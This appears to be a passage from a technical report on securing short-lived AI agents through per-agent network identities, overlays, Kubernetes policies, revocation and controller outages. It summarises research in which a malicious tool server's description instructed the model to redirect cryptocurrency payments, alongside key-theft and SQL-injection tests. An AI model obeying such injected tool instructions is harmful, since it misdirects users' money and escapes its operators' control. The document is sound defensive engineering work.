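| What holds the identity | Who else can use its path |
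|---|---|
| A router serving a subnet | Other machines that send traffic through it |
| The host | Every program on the machine, including other agents |
| A pod | Every container in the pod, including tool servers |
| The agent's process | Any program that can read the process's key |
| A single task | Anyone who copies the credential before it expires |

A host identity is the easiest to manage, because an administrator enrols the machine once and agents can then start and stop on it. But if Ana's copy and Ben's copy run on the same machine, the controller can't distinguish them, and both can reach every service that the machine may dial. Network filters can have the same problem. Kubernetes lets a pod use its node's network directly, and most network plugins then ignore any policy written for that pod and treat its traffic as the node's.

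A pod identity separates Ana's copy of the agent from Ben's if each has its own pod, but it doesn't separate containers within a pod. A reply to prasadakhil97 in *OpenZiti support for pods within same node* explains that containers in the same pod share a network interface, so an OpenZiti proxy placed beside the agent serves the whole pod. Kubernetes policies also apply equally to every container in a pod.

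To give a process its own identity, a developer builds the overlay's software into the agent. Other programs then have no proxy to use, but the agent's private key must be stored where the agent can read it. Other programs running under the same user account can usually read the key too, and an agent that runs shell commands routinely starts such programs.

A credential issued for a single task can expire when the task ends, and it lets logs record each task separately. It limits which tools the agent can reach only if someone decides which ones the task needs. If every task gets the same role, the agent's access stays the same even though its credential changes.

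### Local tools that inherit the agent's privileges

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that a local tool server often inherits the operating-system privileges of the agent that starts it. A tool that fetches weather forecasts can therefore read the user's SSH keys, and probably the agent's overlay key. If the tool connects to the ledger with the overlay key, the controller will identify it as the agent.

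AgentBound gives each tool server a list of permissions, modelled on those of Android apps. The server's developer supplies a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or making outbound connections. When the agent first starts the server, the user approves specific folders and web addresses within those limits. AgentBound then runs the unmodified server in a Docker container that holds only the approved folders and settings, with a firewall that blocks connections to all but the approved addresses.

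Since few developers have written such manifests, Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them from the source code of 296 popular servers. Of these, 83.1% needed outbound network access, so a company can't simply run its local tools offline. The researchers sent 96 of the drafts to the servers' developers. Most never replied, 17 accepted the draft as correct and four rejected it. The paper's accuracy figure of 80.9% is based on these replies. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the drafts agreed with theirs on 96.5% of individual permissions. Most of the disagreements were permissions missing from the draft, an error that breaks a tool but doesn't expose anything.

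The researchers then ran malicious servers inside the containers. One tried to steal an SSH key but couldn't find the file. Another, posing as a Google Maps tool, tried to send its requests to a hidden address, and the firewall blocked them. But AgentBound didn't stop a time-telling tool whose description instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different, legitimate tool. It also didn't stop an SQL injection attack on a database that the server was allowed to use. These last two attacks stayed within the permissions that the user had approved.

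AgentBound looks up the IP address of each permitted host only once, when the container starts. This suits a tool that runs for minutes better than one that runs for weeks, because the provider may change the address. The container also downloads and installs the server's package before the firewall rules take effect, so a malicious installation script could contact any address. A company can avoid this by building and checking the container image in advance.

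### Tool servers that confuse their callers

A caller can also borrow a tool server's privileges. Suppose Ana's copy of the agent causes the staff directory's tool server to log in to the directory as Ana. If the server reuses that login for the next caller, Ben's copy can call five minutes later and search the directory as Ana, even though Ana's copy has stopped and the company has deleted its certificate.

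Huang, Dai and colleagues (March 2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this problem caller identity confusion. They studied 6,137 open-source MCP servers written in Python or JavaScript. Their program traced every path in each server's code from the start of a tool call to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file, and looked for a check on the current caller along the way. When it found a check whose effect was unclear, it ran the server locally, called the tool and recorded whether the call succeeded.

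By this method, 2,846 of the servers (46.4%) were insecure. The researchers sorted them into overlapping groups:

- About 1,280 had tools that checked nothing.
- About 240 checked once, stored the result and reused it for later calls.
- About 1,640 made some check while running but relied on stored state or applied it inconsistently.

The breakdown accounts for only about 5,400 servers. If the program couldn't classify the rest, the insecure share of those it did classify is closer to 53%. Only 23 of the roughly 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were secure, so popularity was not a reliable sign of security. One server for the messaging service Slack logs in once with a powerful token and then acts for anyone who can call it.

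These figures describe code, and Huang and colleagues tested no deployed servers. Their program also treated local and remote servers alike, although other machines normally can't call a local server that uses standard input and output. The count is therefore a poor estimate of how many servers an outsider could exploit today, but it is better evidence that developers often assume a server will have only one caller. That is a bad assumption at a company that starts dozens of agents an hour. In a hand-checked sample, the program's authorisation analysis missed 8–10% of what it should have found and had a false positive rate of 4–5%.

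An overlay or a filter reduces the number of callers who can exploit the confusion, but Ana's and Ben's copies are both allowed to use the directory, so the server itself has to tell them apart. Huang and colleagues recommend that the server create a separate session when a client first connects and tie the login to that session. MCP dropped its opening handshake in July, so a server that follows the current version has to check the caller's token and select the matching login on every request.

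### A new certificate for every agent

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that gives each running agent its own identity and uses OpenZiti for its network. Benkovich and Valkov both work for Agyn, the company that develops the platform.

When a user starts a conversation with an agent, Agyn creates a copy of the agent for that user and conversation. The platform fetches the secrets each copy needs, requests a new OpenZiti identity for it and starts a Kubernetes pod. The agent presents its certificate whenever it contacts one of the platform's services, and the first service to receive a request passes the agent's identity on to the others. The agent reports every ten seconds that it is active. By default, Agyn stops the pod and deletes the identity after five minutes without activity. If the user writes again, a new copy starts with a new identity and the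 old copy's files.

Each tool server runs in its own container within the pod, with separate files and processes. Agyn puts a tool's password only in that tool's container. This keeps the password from the agent, much like a gateway that adds credentials.

This is a sensible way to combine the levels of identity, but the containers in a pod still share a loopback interface, so a compromised tool server could try to call the others. They also share the pod's OpenZiti proxy, so the compromised server could probably reach the overlay under the agent's identity. Benkovich and Valkov don't describe a control that would prevent this. A new certificate also leaves the old files in place, so if an attacker gets one copy to save malicious instructions in its workspace, the next copy will find them there.

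The paper's only evaluation is a table comparing Agyn with four rival platforms on seven features, and only Agyn has all seven. The paper reports no timings or attack tests, so its claim that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or reach unauthorised services is an untested design goal. Benkovich and Valkov also list finer-grained rules on which services an agent may dial as future work.

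OpenZiti's *Secure Your Kubernetes Workloads with Ephemeral Zero-Trust Identities* describes how to give each pod a short-lived identity without a special platform. When a pod starts, a small container creates a key and a certificate, signs the certificate with the company's certificate authority (CA), and enrols with the OpenZiti controller. The controller accepts any certificate from that CA, so no administrator has to approve each pod. The key stays in memory and is lost when the pod stops.

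One weak point of the recipe is that the start-up container needs access to the CA's private key to sign its own certificate. An intruder who copied that key could keep enrolling machines, much as the intruder at Hugging Face did with a reusable key. Having a separate service sign the certificates would be safer, because no pod would hold the CA's key.

The other weak point is the clean-up job, which runs once a day and deletes only identities more than 24 hours old. An identity created just after one run can therefore stay in the controller for almost 48 hours. If somebody copied the pod's key while the pod was running, the copy may work until the certificate expires or the job deletes the identity. It is better to delete the identity when the pod stops, as Agyn does, and keep the daily job to remove any that were missed.

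### Counting the rules

To see how large Griffiths's "connectivity tax" on rule changes could be, suppose the company has 40 agents running at any time, in four teams of ten. Each team does one job and uses three tools of its own.

A company that runs 40 agents at once, each with access to three tools, needs 40 × 3 = 120 rules if every rule pairs one agent's address with one tool's address. If each agent runs for ten minutes and its replacement gets a new address, the company starts 240 agents an hour. Each replacement requires removing three rules and adding three, which adds up to 1,440 changes an hour, too many for any approval process that involves people.

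On an overlay, the company can give each team's agents a role and each team's tools a label. It then needs four dial policies, one for each team, and four bind policies for the tool servers. A new agent gets its role when it enrols, and the rules stay as they are.

Kubernetes policies that select pods by label save just as much work. The company writes four outbound policies for the agents and four inbound policies for the tools, and these apply to a new pod as soon as it has its team's label.

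| Method | Rules | Rule changes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of addresses | 120 | 1,440 |
| Labels on pods | 8 | 0 |
| Roles on an overlay | 8 | 0 |

If each team's agents had their own subnet, 12 address rules would cover all 40 agents and would rarely change, but the rules would also admit anything else in those subnets.

The argument about upkeep therefore counts mainly against rules for individual addresses, and gives little reason to prefer an overlay to label-based microsegmentation. Griffiths recommends that companies measure this upkeep, including the time they spend on firewall changes, exceptions and approval tickets, but gives no measurements. A fair comparison would also include the work of running the overlay. OpenZiti's recipe describes this as "real, ongoing work", with controllers to upgrade and routers to scale, and offers NetFoundry's paid service as an alternative.

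An overlay has a clearer advantage when the agent and the tool run in different places. A Kubernetes policy can't select a pod in another company's cloud by its label, so it has to use an address range. An overlay identity works the same way wherever the agent runs. This helps little if a company keeps all its agents and tools in one cluster, but it could save a lot of work if its agents call tools across several clouds.

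Both kinds of short rule list are also less precise than the long one, because all ten agents in a team have the same access, whatever each is working on. According to an answer in *Auto service policies deletion after service delete*, a discussion on OpenZiti's forum, a policy also stays in place after somebody deletes the service it was written for, and any new identity with the right attribute gains access through it. If somebody reuses an old role name, the agents that receive it may get permissions that nobody meant to give them.

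### Withdrawing access from a running agent

Suppose Ana's copy of the agent starts behaving strangely, and an administrator wants to cut it off from the ledger. A rule against new connections won't stop it if it already has a connection open and can keep sending claims over it.

OpenZiti closes open connections when an administrator withdraws access. According to OpenZiti's *Session Types*, the administrator can also revoke every token for an identity, all tokens from one login, or a single token. Unless revoked, an access token lasts 30 minutes by default, and the agent can renew it for up to 24 hours without logging in again. Both limits are long for an agent that runs for five minutes, but the company can shorten them.

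Other access products may respond more slowly, depending on which setting the administrator changes. According to Appgate's *Disable, change, or remove access*, disabling a local user in its SDP product takes effect only when the user next signs in or renews a token, so an administrator who only disabled the user in an emergency would leave the session running. Adding the user to a denylist revokes the current tokens.

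Network filters vary even more in how they treat open connections when rules change. AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking* says that after a customer removes a security group rule, tracked connections continue until they time out. The default timeout for an idle TCP connection is 350 seconds on the newest machine types and five days on most others. An agent that sends data occasionally may be able to keep its connection open indefinitely. To cut it immediately, the customer can add a blocking rule to the subnet's network ACL, a simpler filter that doesn't track connections. In Kubernetes, whether a new policy closes open connections depends on the network plugin, so a company has to test this itself.

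Checks at the service can also be slow to cut off access. Snowflake lets customers log in through an outside identity provider, and until recently, disabling that link didn't affect anyone already logged in. Snowflake's *Security integrations* announces a 2026 change that closes such a session at its next request. A tool server that checks a token on every call can likewise refuse the next call, but only if it also checks whether the token has been revoked. If it checks only the signature and expiry date, a revoked token works until it expires.

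The quickest way to cut off a short-lived agent is usually to stop its container, which stops the agent from using any connection, even those the rules allow. The administrator should then revoke the agent's identity in case somebody has copied the key. Neither step undoes what the agent has already done, so somebody still has to check the ledger for false claims.

### When the controller is down

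An overlay's controller has to approve every new circuit, so an outage could stop every agent at once. A company can reduce this risk by running several controllers as a cluster. OpenZiti's *Failure Scenarios* explains what still works when some of them fail.

If every controller is down, open circuits keep carrying traffic but can't switch to a new route when a router on the path fails. An agent can open a new circuit as long as it and the necessary routers can reach one working controller. Changing the cluster's shared records requires a majority of the voting controllers, so a cluster of three can still make changes after losing one, and a cluster of five after losing two.

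The records include identities, so short-lived agents depend on the controllers more than long-lived ones do. If two of three controllers fail, the remaining one can still create circuits for an agent that already has an identity, as a forum answer in *HA Cluster* confirms. But a new agent that needs its own identity can't enrol. If the company's 40 agents each run for ten minutes, all of them will stop within ten minutes of the failure, and none will be replaced. Host identities would avoid this problem because new agents could start on machines that were already enrolled, but they would protect the company less well against a hijacked agent.

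A tool server that starts or reconnects during the outage can't register with the overlay either, so agents can't reach it. A policy change also needs a majority, so an administrator can't use one to cut off a hijacked agent whose circuits are still open. The administrator could still stop the agent's container or block the agent with a separately managed firewall.

Routine upgrades also stop new agents from enrolling, because a cluster accepts no changes while its controllers are running different versions. A company could prepare by enrolling spare identities before an upgrade and giving them to agents as they start, but each unused identity is one more credential to protect.

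Cisco's *Intermittent API call failures* (2026) reports a fault in the identity service behind its Secure Access product. The fault, which Cisco resolved on 15 July, affected enrolment, new policies and new user connections, while existing traffic continued. A program that enrolled afresh for every task would have been much more exposed than one that stayed connected all day, which might not have been affected at all.

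Griffiths recommends that operators of industrial equipment decide in advance what happens when a controller is degraded. For example, machines could fall back on a stored copy of the policy, allow only reading, or refuse everything. It makes sense to decide this in advance for agents too. The expenses agent can stop, because claims can wait for an hour, but a company may want a fallback for an agent that helps repair its network.

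Plain firewall rules hold up better in an outage, since a firewall keeps applying its existing rules when its management system is unavailable. Token checks fall in between, because a tool server with a stored copy of the identity provider's public keys can keep verifying tokens, but agents can't get new ones until the provider is back.

### How long an agent waits before it can start

On a Mac and a Linux virtual machine, Bühler and colleagues found that a tool server took about 90 to 430 milliseconds longer to start in an AgentBound container than without one, averaged over five runs. Once the server was running, each operation took less than a millisecond longer. They did not count the time to download and install the server's package, which could add a much longer delay if the container does this at every start.

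The researchers consider the start-up delay negligible because an agent normally starts a tool once and uses it many times. The delay of 430 milliseconds is about 0.1% of the running time of a five-minute agent, but it would add about a seventh to the total time of an agent that finishes in three seconds.

Neither Benkovich and Valkov nor OpenZiti's recipe gives figures for how long an agent takes to get its identity or how fast data moves once it is connected. Judging by the number of steps, short-lived agents probably have more overhead. NetFoundry notes that a program can usually keep one login for as long as it runs and share its router connections among all the services it uses. A long-running agent therefore goes through most of OpenZiti's connection sequence once, while a short-lived agent with its own identity repeats it at every start and has to enrol first. A speed test with a client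 that is already connected would miss most of this overhead.

A company considering an overlay for short-lived agents should measure the time from starting the pod to the first successful tool call. It should also repeat the test with 40 agents starting together, because they all need the same controllers. It can measure the effect on throughput by sending a large file to a tool server through the overlay, then directly, and comparing the transfer speeds.

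Network policies can delay an agent too. When a pod starts, Kubernetes may apply the rules that isolate it before the rules that permit its connections, so the pod may briefly have no network access. It may also reach one tool immediately and another only a few seconds later. A start-up container can delay the agent until all its tools respond.

If the company creates a policy and a pod at about the same time, the pod may start before the network plugin has processed the policy, and run unprotected until then. Kubernetes offers no way to check when the plugin has finished. Policies for short-lived agents should therefore be in place and tested well before the first agent starts. Role labels make this easy, whereas rules that need each new agent's address can't be written in advance.
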